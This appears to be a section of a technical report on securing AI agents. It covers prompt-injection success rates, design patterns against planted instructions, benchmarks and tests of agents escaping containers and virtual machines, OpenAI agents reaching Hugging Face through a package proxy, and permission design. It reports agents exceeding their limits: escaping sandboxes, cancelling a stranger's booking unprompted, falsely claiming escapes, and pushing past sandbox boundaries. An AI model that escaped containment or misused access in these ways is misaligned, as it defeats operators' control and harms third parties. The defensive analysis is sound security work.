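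In scenarios it had not trained on, GPT-Red succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-5.1, an older model. It also got an AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut prices to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI has trained its models on GPT-Red's attacks since GPT-5.3. GPT-5.6 Sol now fails against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which are instructions that arrive in the user's own message.

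That figure measures resistance to the same attacker that OpenAI used in training. On an outside test of planted text, discussed below, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, about 60 times as often. Planted text is a different kind of attack, so the training cannot explain the whole gap, but developers' results against their own attackers deserve some suspicion. Adding more attacks does not always improve training, either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

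Anthropic's probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In some products, a classifier also checks the model's proposed actions and blocks those that look dangerous, a combination Anthropic calls auto mode. Planted text then has to get past the probes, the model and the classifier.

Auto mode blocks more dangerous commands than people do when asked for permission. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (2026) describes a study published by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent. Partway through each session, they received a permission request for an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of such commands.

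Published defences of these kinds have a poor record against attackers who adapt. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 of them with attacks tailored to each, and got through most of them more than 90% of the time. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds to try to extract secrets from models. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, but a filter that checked the model's replies with ordinary code let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

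Nobody can persuade ordinary code to make an exception, but the operator must be able to specify what the code should look for. That is easy for a password and much harder for a mailbox, where almost any sentence might be confidential.

### Success rates in 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model. The table gives results with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

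| Setting | Attempts per task | Added safeguards | Successful attempts | Tasks with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | None | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Coding | 200 | Probes | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a desktop | 200 | None | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Operating a desktop | 200 | Probes | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 10 | None | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Using a web browser | 10 | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 129 |

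This is fast progress from Opus 4.8, the previous model in the line. Without added safeguards, 7.03% of attempts against it succeeded in coding and 31.5% in the browser. VentureBeat reports that when attackers targeted Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, through a graphical interface, they had succeeded by the 200th attempt 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

A more capable model can be easier to take over. Claude Mythos 5 is more capable than Claude Sonnet 5, but without safeguards, 29.7% of browser takeover attempts against it succeeded, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5.

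The coding figures may make Opus 5 look somewhat more secure than it is. The attacking tool had tuned its attacks on earlier models, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. In other ways the tests made attacks easier, because the attacker knew the tasks in advance and had many tries at each.

Anthropic compared its models with its rivals' on a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and several developers. It contains 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on many models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and its rivals' models through their public services, which may have had safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in the result,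 but the gap is large.

Cross reports OpenAI's October 2026 figures for a later model, GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of planted ones. Nearly 3% of planted attacks still worked on OpenAI's own test. The tests differ, so this figure doesn't show whether OpenAI has caught up with Anthropic.

Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against Claude Code in auto mode. According to Willison, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 or two other Claude models. Even if the attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, 720 failures would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. The attempts were probably not independent, since each scenario ran ten times, and probably not typical, since real attackers do not keep to a fixed list.

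A few weeks later, in August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on the same setup. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that Rehberger's main attack worked in three of five runs, and that two versions of another attack worked in three and four of five. Rehberger acknowledges that five runs are far too few to give a reliable rate, but they do show that a new attack can work. His results and Trajectory Labs' can both be right, because Trajectory Labs tested auto mode against a fixed set of attacks, while Rehberger looked for one that it would miss.

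PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks, also records successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor works in AI security, so it has some interest in finding successful attacks.

### Why a low rate is not enough

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 0.2% per attempt, the attacker has an even chance of succeeding after about 350 attempts, and sending that many emails costs almost nothing.

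Repeated attacks on an agent are not independent in practice. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates for an older model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% after ten and 99% after 100. Persistence helped the attacker a great deal, but less than independence would predict, probably because attacks nearly always fail on some tasks and succeed easily on others.

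In Opus 5's desktop results, attacks succeeded in an average of 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times. All of these successes came in one of the 14 tasks, where about one attempt in 13 worked. This low average is reassuring if attackers choose their targets at random, but an attacker who can find the weak task can focus on it.

Anthropic replies that real attackers usually do not know how their target has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. This argument is fair for an agent that a company built for itself, but weaker for a product that anyone can buy, because the attacker can practise on a private copy until something works and then send the victim a single message. An attacker who plants text on a public page doesn't need a particular victim. Every agent that reads the page gives the attacker another attempt, and agents with the same weights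 tend to fall for the same text.

*The Economist* has suggested that AI engineers should accept unreliable components and build in spare strength, as Victorian engineers did with iron of uncertain quality. Willison agrees with much of that argument but rejects it for security. If one attack in a hundred gets through, an attacker will look for that one, whereas Victorian engineers had no opponent searching for the weakest beam. Redundancy helps against accidents, and layered filters make attacks harder, but a low average success rate is not enough protection when a single successful attack would do serious harm. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

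### Removing the possibility

Even if planted text sometimes succeeds, the operator can limit what the attacker gains. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of three properties that makes data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The mail assistant has all three. If the operator removes any one of them, an attacker can no longer use planted text to steal the owner's private data.

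External communication is usually the easiest capability to give up. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts outgoing network requests using fixed rules rather than a model's judgement. Planted text can still distort an answer, but an attacker has far fewer ways to get data out. OpenAI's security chief recommends the mode only for people at elevated risk, because it removes useful functions.

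Meta's Rule of Two (2025) extends the idea beyond theft. In any one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, or it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person has to supervise. Covering changes as well as communication makes sense, because an agent that deletes its owner's mail does damage without sending anything out. But two properties can still be enough for harm. An agent that reads strangers' messages and posts in public could publish an attacker's text under its owner's name, even without access to private data. The rule also falls back on human supervision, which did badly in the study of 1,053 developers.

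Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that an agent must be built so that untrusted text it has read cannot trigger any action with harmful consequences. They offer six design patterns for doing this, each of which makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

| Pattern | Restriction | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Almost nothing |
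| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads outside text | Change the content of a planned action |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, say, only yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | One model has tools but reads no outside text; another reads it but has no tools | Corrupt the text that the second model produces |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside text arrives | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
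| Context-minimisation | The harness removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the lookup, but not the wording of the answer |

CaMeL, a framework Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies the code-then-execute pattern. Suppose the mail assistant's owner asks it to send Ben a summary of the morning's messages.

1. A planning model reads the owner's request, and nothing else. It writes a short program: fetch the messages, have them summarised, send the summary to Ben.
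2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line. It fetches the messages and stores them under a name, such as "messages", which the program can pass around without the planning model ever reading the contents.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and writes the summary. The line about tulips reaches this model and may well influence it.
4. The software sends the summary to Ben. The program contains no step for replying to the garden centre, so no reply goes out, whatever the second model wrote.

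The guarantee covers which actions happen but not their content. A planted line could still put a false statement into Ben's summary, or text aimed at Ben's own assistant. Taking the recipient from the mail itself is also a problem, as in a request to answer whoever complained about a late delivery. The program shows where each piece of data comes from, so the software can detect that a stranger's message supplied the address and ask the owner before sending. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect such tracking to make human checks more efficient, since people would see fewer, better-chosen questions. Microsoft's FIDES, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions, also controls how information flows through an agent.

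How much usefulness an agent loses depends on how much it has to improvise. For a mail assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect little loss in most uses, because strangers' messages should rarely decide which actions it takes. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because if the model may not see a query's results, it cannot judge whether they answer the question or whether to try another query. Repairing a program is harder still, because each error message affects what to do next, so a plan written before the first test would often be useless by the second.

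Design limits can also have gaps. Claude Cowork's network filter allowed traffic only to approved destinations, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. Outside researchers showed that planted text could make the agent upload the user's files to an attacker's account on that service. Anthropic concluded that approving a destination means approving everything an agent can do there, and changed the filter to accept only requests carrying the session's own token. In July 2026 Willison described a similar gap in Claude's chat product. A rule about which web addresses it could visit was slightly too loose, and a researcher used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since tightened the rule.

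But a hole like this is an ordinary software fault, and fixing it closes that route permanently. Further training only makes a model less likely to be manipulated by a given piece of text, which is a good reason to rely on design limits for the worst outcomes and on training and filters for the rest.

Coding agents are hard to secure because they tend to need the whole trifecta. They read code written by strangers, work on private projects and download packages from the internet. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. Willison is impressed by Anthropic's results but doubts that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious package whose installation looks like a normal part of running the tests. He recommends keeping valuable things out of the agent's reach, such as by giving it only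 credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits. An attacker who takes over that agent would still get the test account and any code in the workspace.

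## How well does a sandbox hold a capable agent?

Keeping valuable things out of an agent's reach works only while the agent stays inside its sandbox. An agent that can repair programs can also look for faults in its sandbox, which is itself software. Its chances of escaping depend largely on how much the sandbox shares with its host, the computer the sandbox runs on.

### What the agent shares with its host

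A program needs the kernel for almost everything it does outside its own memory, such as opening a file, starting another program or sending data. The Linux kernel accepts several hundred kinds of request, and a flaw in the code behind any of them may expose the whole computer. Stronger isolation mostly works by limiting the requests that the agent's commands can make to the host's kernel.

| Isolation | Shared with the host | What a flaw there could expose | Main cost |
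|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The kernel, and every file and service the rules don't forbid | The whole host | Hardly any speed, but somebody has to write and maintain the rules |
| Container | The kernel | The host and its other containers | Hardly any speed |
| Container with a substitute kernel (gVisor) | A small set of requests to the host's kernel | The substitute kernel, then the host if there is a second flaw | Slower work with files and networks; some programs fail |
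| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | The processor, the kernel's virtualisation code and a few simulated devices | The host and its other virtual machines | Memory for a second kernel; fewer features |
| Separate computer | The network, and any shared storage or management system | Whatever else uses that network | A whole machine, which the operator has to wipe between tasks |
| No outside network | Only what people carry in and out | The systems those files later reach | No downloads, searches or online services |

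Process restrictions are rules that the kernel applies to a program, such as allowing it to read only one folder. A container adds a private view of files, running programs and network connections, so the agent seems to have a computer to itself. In both cases, the same kernel enforces the limits and answers the agent's requests. A container specialist therefore advises against running untrusted work on a shared kernel at all, since one kernel flaw is enough for a break-out (iximiuz Labs, *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*).

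Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It handles most of the container's requests itself and passes only a few kinds to the host's kernel. To escape, an attacker has to take over the second kernel and then find a flaw in the host's kernel that those few kinds of request can reach. Each request takes longer because it goes through the second kernel. This hardly slows a long calculation, but it does slow building a program from thousands of small files, which coding agents do often.

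Firecracker, which Amazon developed for its cloud services, runs each workload in a minimal virtual machine. An ordinary virtual machine simulates many more devices, including displays and rarely used old hardware, and all the code that simulates them is open to attack. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, note that the largest cloud companies typically rely on tools such as Firecracker and gVisor. Much open-source agent software uses plain containers instead, because they are fast and compatible with almost everything. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove rights that the work doesn't need.

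Rashidi's survey found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark, so it is hard to say how much speed an operator gives up with each step. One design in the survey, which keeps an assistant's add-on apps separate, has a reported overhead of less than 30% on most of its test queries. Another can save and restore a sandbox's state in a few milliseconds, which makes it faster to undo an agent's mistakes.

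The last two rows of the table, unlike the others, concern the network, and an operator can combine them with any of the rest. An agent with open internet access can do plenty of damage without escaping, even if its virtual machine is flawless. Separate computers are expensive at scale because a company needs one for every instance. Disconnecting agents from the internet also takes work because the private network has to include the model's servers, much like the isolated network that SL5 requires.

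### Breaking out of containers

Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute measured how often agents can escape from containers. Their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, places an agent in a container with a deliberate weakness and asks it to read a file on the host. The host is itself a virtual machine with no known flaws, so an agent that escapes is still inside a second sandbox. An agent succeeds only if it returns the exact text of the file, which matters because some models falsely claimed to have escaped.

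The 18 tasks cover three layers of software:

- Four tasks attack orchestration, the software that manages containers across many computers. In one, an account has more rights than it should.
- Eight attack the runtime, which creates and starts containers. Several of these are plain configuration mistakes, such as letting the container write to one of the host's folders.
- Six attack the kernel or the way it separates containers.

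A security expert graded each task by how long an experienced professional would need, from 1 (under ten minutes) to 5 (one or two hours). Two other experts graded the tasks independently, and their grades were usually within one point of the first expert's.

Each model had five runs at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per run. The large models usually escaped at difficulty levels 1 and 2. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each escaped in 40% of runs, and neither escaped at levels 4 or 5. Those two levels contain only five tasks between them, so each model had about 25 runs there. A model with a one-in-ten chance of escaping per run would fail all 25 about 7% of the time, so a low success rate could have gone undetected.

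Newer models made these results out of date within two months of publication. Marchand and colleagues tested the newer models with a limit of 100 million tokens and revised the paper. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5, solved every task at least once, including all those at levels 4 and 5.

| Model | Token limit per run | Successful runs across all tasks |
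|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% |

The larger budget probably explains some of the improvement. In the original tests, each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Many of those runs cost only about a dollar. An operator whose sandbox holds in a one-dollar test has therefore learned little about whether it would hold if the agent kept trying.

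Mythos Preview failed in 14 of its 90 runs. In all 14, the sandbox had stopped responding, typically because the agent's own attack had crashed it. Marchand and colleagues reasonably count these as failures, since a crash in real use would end the agent's work and attract attention. However, no run ended with Mythos Preview still confined in a working container.

GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5, probably partly because it gave up before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed runs. In many runs it asked for proof of authorisation or declined to continue. Its low score therefore reflects its willingness as well as its skill, and is weak evidence of how strong the container was.

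The researchers planted all the weaknesses, choosing ones that were already documented. This makes the benchmark good for comparing models, because the targets stay the same and each is known to have a solution. It also shows fairly directly what happens when an operator makes a common mistake or falls behind on updates. But it can't show how often real sandboxes have such weaknesses, or how an agent would fare against a container without any. The agents were told to escape, and nobody was watching for intruders, so the results don't show how often an agent would try to escape unprompted or succeed unnoticed.

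The models may also have benefited from remembering published material. Most of the weaknesses have public write-ups, some ten years old, and one model recalled a widely published default key and the web address where it could find a copy. According to Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026), the original tests revealed no new flaws. The AI Security Institute keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations, and this set should stay informative longer than the public one.

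### Breaking out of a virtual machine

SandboxEscapeBench used virtual machines as the safe outer layer and did not test whether agents could escape from them. A few months later, a researcher at the security firm Trail of Bits did test this. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes how the researcher set GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, against the kind of virtual machine the researcher normally used as a sandbox. Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes this account, and the security writer Bruce Schneier adds only his own verdict on the idea, "It won't work".

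The task was again to read a file on the host. The agent could do anything inside the virtual machine, and it could download source code and research papers. It worked for hours with very little help, and the researcher mainly restarted the computer when it froze. After each success, the researcher strengthened the target.

1. The host ran an older, stable version of Linux. After about an hour it froze, because the agent had built and tried an attack on a kernel flaw that had become public a few weeks earlier. Trail of Bits counts this as the first of three escapes, although the attack crashed the host instead of reaching the file.
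2. The researcher installed every update available for that version. The agent escaped by combining two flaws in the software that gave the virtual machine its network connection. The developers had already repaired one of them without labelling it a security problem, and this Linux version still contained both.
3. The researcher rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source code, with only the features the test needed. The agent took about 12 hours, abandoned several approaches, and escaped through a chain of four flaws. Three of these had been unknown.
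4. Against Firecracker, the agent crashed the host through kernel flaws but didn't escape. The researcher thinks it might have done so with more time.

One model made two complete escapes, both from the same computer. The set-up also favoured the agent in some ways. The agent started outside the virtual machine and connected to it from there, so that a crash inside would not end the run. Starting outside may have made it easier for the agent to learn which software the host was running. The researcher had also switched off the host's protections against processor flaws, but the agent found exploiting those flaws too unreliable and did not need to.

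Even with these reservations, the third stage is strong evidence, because the agent escaped from a target that was more up to date than most people's computers and had fewer features. I don't think the Firecracker result proves that small virtual machines are safe. It was a single failed attempt, and the crashes show that the agent could reach flaws in the part of the kernel that Firecracker shares with its host.

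Some of the simpler precautions also worked. The agent found a flaw in the simulated display but couldn't exploit it because the researcher had turned the display off. It also found a flaw in the host's print server, but process restrictions on that server kept the agent from reaching the file. Trail of Bits recommends purpose-built software such as Firecracker, fast updates, close monitoring, limits on how long agents run, and a fresh environment for each use.

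### The reach of an approved service

Many agents can reach other systems without breaking out of their virtual machine, because the operator has given them a way to do so. A coding agent, for example, needs software packages from the internet. A cautious operator blocks all traffic except to a package proxy, an internal server that fetches packages from public sites and keeps copies. The sandbox then has no internet connection of its own, but it can reach a server that has one.

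If the agent can take over the proxy, it can use the proxy's connection. At OpenAI in July 2026, agents used previously unknown flaws in such a proxy to get onto the internet and eventually into Hugging Face. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) concludes that if an agent can take over a service on a list of approved destinations, it can reach whatever that service can reach. Operators usually check such a list for places where data could leak out, but they are less likely to check what each service can connect to or how well it would withstand an attack from inside.

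This differs from the gap in Claude Cowork's filter, where Anthropic's service worked as designed but the filter allowed too much of it. Here the service stops working as designed, so rules about its normal functions may no longer hold.

GitLab recommends blocking proxy functions that a client never needs, such as administrative controls for an agent that only downloads packages. It also recommends watching for unusual traffic, which should stand out because a package proxy's normal traffic is repetitive. More generally, operators should protect any internal service that untrusted code can reach as carefully as if it were exposed to the internet.

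The most useful measure is a separate firewall on the far side of the proxy, which allows the proxy to contact only the sites that supply its packages. An agent that takes over the proxy can then reach only those sites, and needs another flaw, in different software, to reach anything else. Even if the firewall holds, the agent could still send data out through a package site that accepts uploads.

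Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 5% chance of taking over the proxy and then a 5% chance of getting through the firewall. If the two chances are independent, it gets out one time in 400, compared with one time in 20 if there were only one barrier. But if both barriers run on the same kernel, and the agent has a 2% chance of finding a flaw that opens both, the overall risk is at least 2%, however good each barrier is by itself. Similarly, if a second firewall is a copy of the first or accepts the same administrator's password, it adds much less protection than an independent one would.

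OpenAI has since adopted this approach. In its technical report on the incident, it concluded that blocking direct internet access is not enough when agents can reach shared services, and that each security goal needs several independent controls. It moved the affected research into small virtual machines and removed the package proxy from that environment. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its new network controls should prevent a single compromised workload or service from giving access to the internet. The company says the work brought "great cost and delays" to its research. In mid-August, many training and evaluation jobs for its next model, Astra, were still waiting to move to the new environment.

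The software that enforces the rules also needs protection. If the network filter runs on the same host as the agent, an agent that escapes its virtual machine may be able to switch the filter off. *Airlock* (November 2026), by researchers at Imperial College London, proposes giving each agent's virtual machine a partner that all of the agent's network and storage traffic must pass through. The two run in separate hardware-protected areas of the processor, similar to those that confidential computing uses for weights. The network rules and credentials therefore stay safe even if the agent fully controls its own virtual machine, and the host never handles the agent's traffic.

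In tests, file operations and small network messages slowed by less than 15%, but network bandwidth fell by half or more. The researchers expect this to matter little for typical agent tasks, which seems plausible for writing code but less so for moving large data sets. *Airlock* doesn't solve the proxy problem by itself, because the partner still forwards permitted requests to services that the agent might take over. Both virtual machines depend on the same kind of processor protection, so a flaw in it could expose both.

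### Would a well-built sandbox have held?

Some people attribute the escapes of 2026 more to careless operators than to capable agents. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of software company Coder argues that many sandboxes lack ordinary access controls and separated privileges, and that the OpenAI incident would have gone very differently in a properly configured one. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, a Georgetown University researcher says that OpenAI had perhaps been "a little sloppy". ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky* attributes Anthropic's similar incidents to a miscommunication that left test environments connected to the internet. The easiest tasks in SandboxEscapeBench also support this view, since they involve ordinary mistakes that an operator could avoid.

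But configuration mistakes don't explain every case. ITPro grants that OpenAI's agents used an unknown flaw, which no setting would have fixed. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in 2026, entrants broke through the security boundaries of the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. Rashidi notes that the rules excluded attacks on agents running in unsafe modes, so the entrants had to find real defects in the products. Trail of Bits' third target also had no obvious mistake that would explain the escape.

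Configuration mistakes are also hard to avoid, even for experts. SandboxEscapeBench's designers were specialists building a sandbox specifically to hold agents that try to escape, but during development models found four ways out that the designers hadn't intended. Two of them relied on default login details in the outer virtual machine. OpenAI adds that several harmless-looking changes over days or weeks can combine into a gap in a secure environment. It wants AI agents to attack its own defences continuously so that it finds such gaps first.

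Operators would benefit from a way to identify weak sandboxes before an agent exploits them. The Coder executive favours a scheme from March 2026 that divides a sandbox into seven layers, from isolating the computer to keeping logs. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4. A rule that the confined program can ignore scores 1, and one that the kernel enforces irreversibly scores 3. This would expose many weak sandboxes. But the scheme grades the design, so a kernel restriction would still score 3 even after somebody discovered a flaw in the kernel. A buyer would also need to know how the sandbox performs against a capable attacker.

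The opposite view is that agents now find flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Repairs often reach users slowly, because after developers publish a fix, the maintainers of each Linux distribution have to adopt it and each operator has to install it. In the meantime, anyone can study the fix to work out what was wrong. Attackers have always done this, but it took skilled people and time. GPT-5.6-Cyber did it in hours, including for a fix that nobody had marked as important.

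Agents have also become more persistent. OpenAI reports that earlier models would stop at a sandbox's limits and return to the user, but a new model built for long tasks often kept looking for a way around them. Some sandboxes may have had a good record only because no agent had seriously tried to escape.

But defenders can use the same models. Trail of Bits reported the unrepaired flaws in the virtual machine software to its developers, so the successful attack should also lead to better software. A defender can search for flaws before putting an agent inside, and can spend longer searching. This helps most when there isn't much code to search. A general-purpose virtual machine has so many features that there may always be another flaw. A small one such as Firecracker might eventually have few flaws left, though nobody has shown that this has happened yet.

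I think the first group is right about most break-outs so far, but wrong if it means that careful settings are enough against an agent skilled at hacking. The operator of such an agent should assume that any single layer will fail. The two sides disagree less in practice than it seems, because people who say a proper sandbox would have held often mean a very strict one. A threat specialist at the security firm Sophos, for example, told IT Brew that tests like OpenAI's belong on systems with no internet connection. That would probably have stopped the agents from reaching Hugging Face, but OpenAI would have had to bring in everything the tests needed by another route, and few companies would accept that for everyday work.

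### The impossibility proof

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that complete containment is impossible even in principle. The paper is about an AI far beyond human ability, but its proof applies to any computer that can run arbitrary programs. The proof treats containment as a prediction problem, in which a checker must determine whether a program will cause harm so that harmful programs can be stopped.

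1. Suppose that a perfect checker exists. Given any program and its input, it always finishes and correctly answers whether running the program would cause harm.
2. Take any harmless program and write a new one that first runs it and then does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm only if the harmless part finishes. The checker's answer therefore reveals whether the harmless part ever finishes.
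4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program. The perfect checker therefore can't exist.

The proof is sound, but it rules out much less than the paper's title suggests. The same kind of reasoning rules out a perfect virus scanner, and virus scanners are still useful. The proof also doesn't rule out a checker that rejects every program it can't show to be safe, though such a checker would reject many harmless programs.

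More importantly, a sandbox limits the channels through which a program can affect the outside world, so the operator doesn't have to predict what the program will do. If a computer has no network connection, the program inside can't send an email, and the operator can be sure of this without knowing what the program computes or whether it will ever finish. This containment can still fail if the operator overlooks a channel or the equipment has a flaw, as the virtual machine test showed, but Turing's result doesn't make these engineering problems unsolvable.

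Prediction becomes a problem again when the agent's work leaves the sandbox. If the agent has written a program, somebody must decide whether to run it outside, and no method can judge every possible program correctly. The heavy containment proposed in 2017 avoided most of this problem by letting out only a few yes-or-no answers. A company that wants working code from its agents can't restrict their output that much, but it can require changes to be small and simple enough for a reviewer to understand.

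## How should an agent's permissions be limited?

Permissions determine what an agent may do on the systems its sandbox lets it reach. In August 2026, Australian media reported that a personal assistant running on Claude had cancelled a stranger's reservation, without being told to, while booking a gym class for its user. The agent had legitimate access to the gym's booking service, which let any caller cancel any reservation, so it could do this without breaking out of anything. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group that writes security guidance, treats this as a failure of authority rather than containment. The agent was allowed to cancel bookings, but its permissions did not specify whose bookings it could cancel.

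CoSAI wants every permission to specify who the agent is acting for, which action it may take, on which resource and under what conditions. For the gym, that might mean the agent may cancel only this user's bookings, and only before the class starts. The gym's server should have enforced this, but the user had no way to fix the server. A careful operator would also run a program on the agent's side that checks each cancellation request against a list of the user's bookings.

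### The confused deputy

Operating-system designers had a similar problem in the 1970s. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare let the compiler write to a protected system folder so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. Because the compiler had permission to write there, it overwrote the billing records.

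The compiler acted on authority from two sources, the user and the company, but had no way to specify which one it was using when it opened a file. Checking the file name would not have solved the problem, because the folder held other sensitive files and some users had good reasons to write there. Tymshare then let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two.

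An AI agent can become the same kind of deputy. When a mail assistant obeys an instruction planted in a newsletter, it uses its owner's authority to carry out a stranger's request. In its blog post *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), the security firm Semgrep predicts that agents will make such deputies more common and recommends Hardy's remedy.

That remedy is the capability, which Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT described in 1966. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies a thing and gives its holder the right to use it. With capabilities, a Tymshare user who wanted debugging output would have passed the compiler a capability for a file of their own. They had no capability for the billing file, so they could not have passed one. The compiler would have used a separate capability for its statistics file and would not have needed a general right to the folder.

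The program therefore gets its permissions from each request rather than from its own general authority. A request to summarise the morning's mail would give it permission only to read those messages, so it could not follow a planted instruction to send a reply. But many tasks need several permissions at once, and planted text can still lead the program to misuse them.

Hardy also warned that systems which added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes combined the disadvantages of both. Companies that deploy agents can rarely avoid such a mixture, because their mail, databases and code stores already use ordinary accounts and access lists. The measures below approximate capabilities within these systems.

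### An identity for each instance

Letting an agent use its owner's login is the easiest way to give it access, but the agent can then do everything the owner can, and the logs do not show which of them acted. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, the technology chief of KloudStax, rules this out and would instead give every agent its own identity. When an agent is working for one person, each request would also carry that person's identity, and the agent could do only what both are permitted to do.

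An agent acting for a user should be able to do only what both the agent and the user are allowed to do. If an engineer is allowed to change code and read customer records, but the agent is only allowed to change code, the agent cannot read customer records for that engineer. Similarly, a junior employee who is not allowed to see salaries cannot look them up through an agent that is.

If each instance has its own identity, rather than sharing one across the whole product, investigators can see which instance acted and the operator can cut it off without stopping the rest. Claude Cowork comes close to this, because Anthropic can revoke a session's token without affecting the user's own login. Anthropic has not settled whether agents should generally have their own identity or inherit their user's permissions, but suggests that the answer may be a blend, of which Thakker's rule is one example.

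### Credentials the agent never sees

A conventional access key works for anyone who holds it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Thakker treats how long a credential lasts and whether the agent ever holds it as separate decisions. A short lifetime limits how long a leaked credential is useful, while never giving the credential to the agent makes a leak less likely.

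A credential proxy can do both:

1. The agent sends a request without any credential.
2. The proxy confirms which instance sent it and checks that the instance may take this action at this destination.
3. The proxy obtains a token that covers only this call and expires soon afterwards.
4. It attaches the token, forwards the request and returns the result to the agent.

The second step is essential because a proxy that attaches credentials to whatever the agent sends is itself a confused deputy. The proxy also needs to run on a different machine from the agent, because the agent may be able to reach secrets stored on its own machine. CoSAI reports several cases in which earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview recovered credentials from the memory of running programs.

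Some services accept only permanent keys, and for these only a proxy can keep the key from the agent. If the agent must hold a short-lived token, the operator should check that the agent can't also renew the token, because Thakker considers the means of renewal equivalent to a long-lived secret. The operator can also tie a token to one machine so that a stolen copy is useless elsewhere. CoSAI blames a permanent database password and a reusable network key for some of the damage that OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

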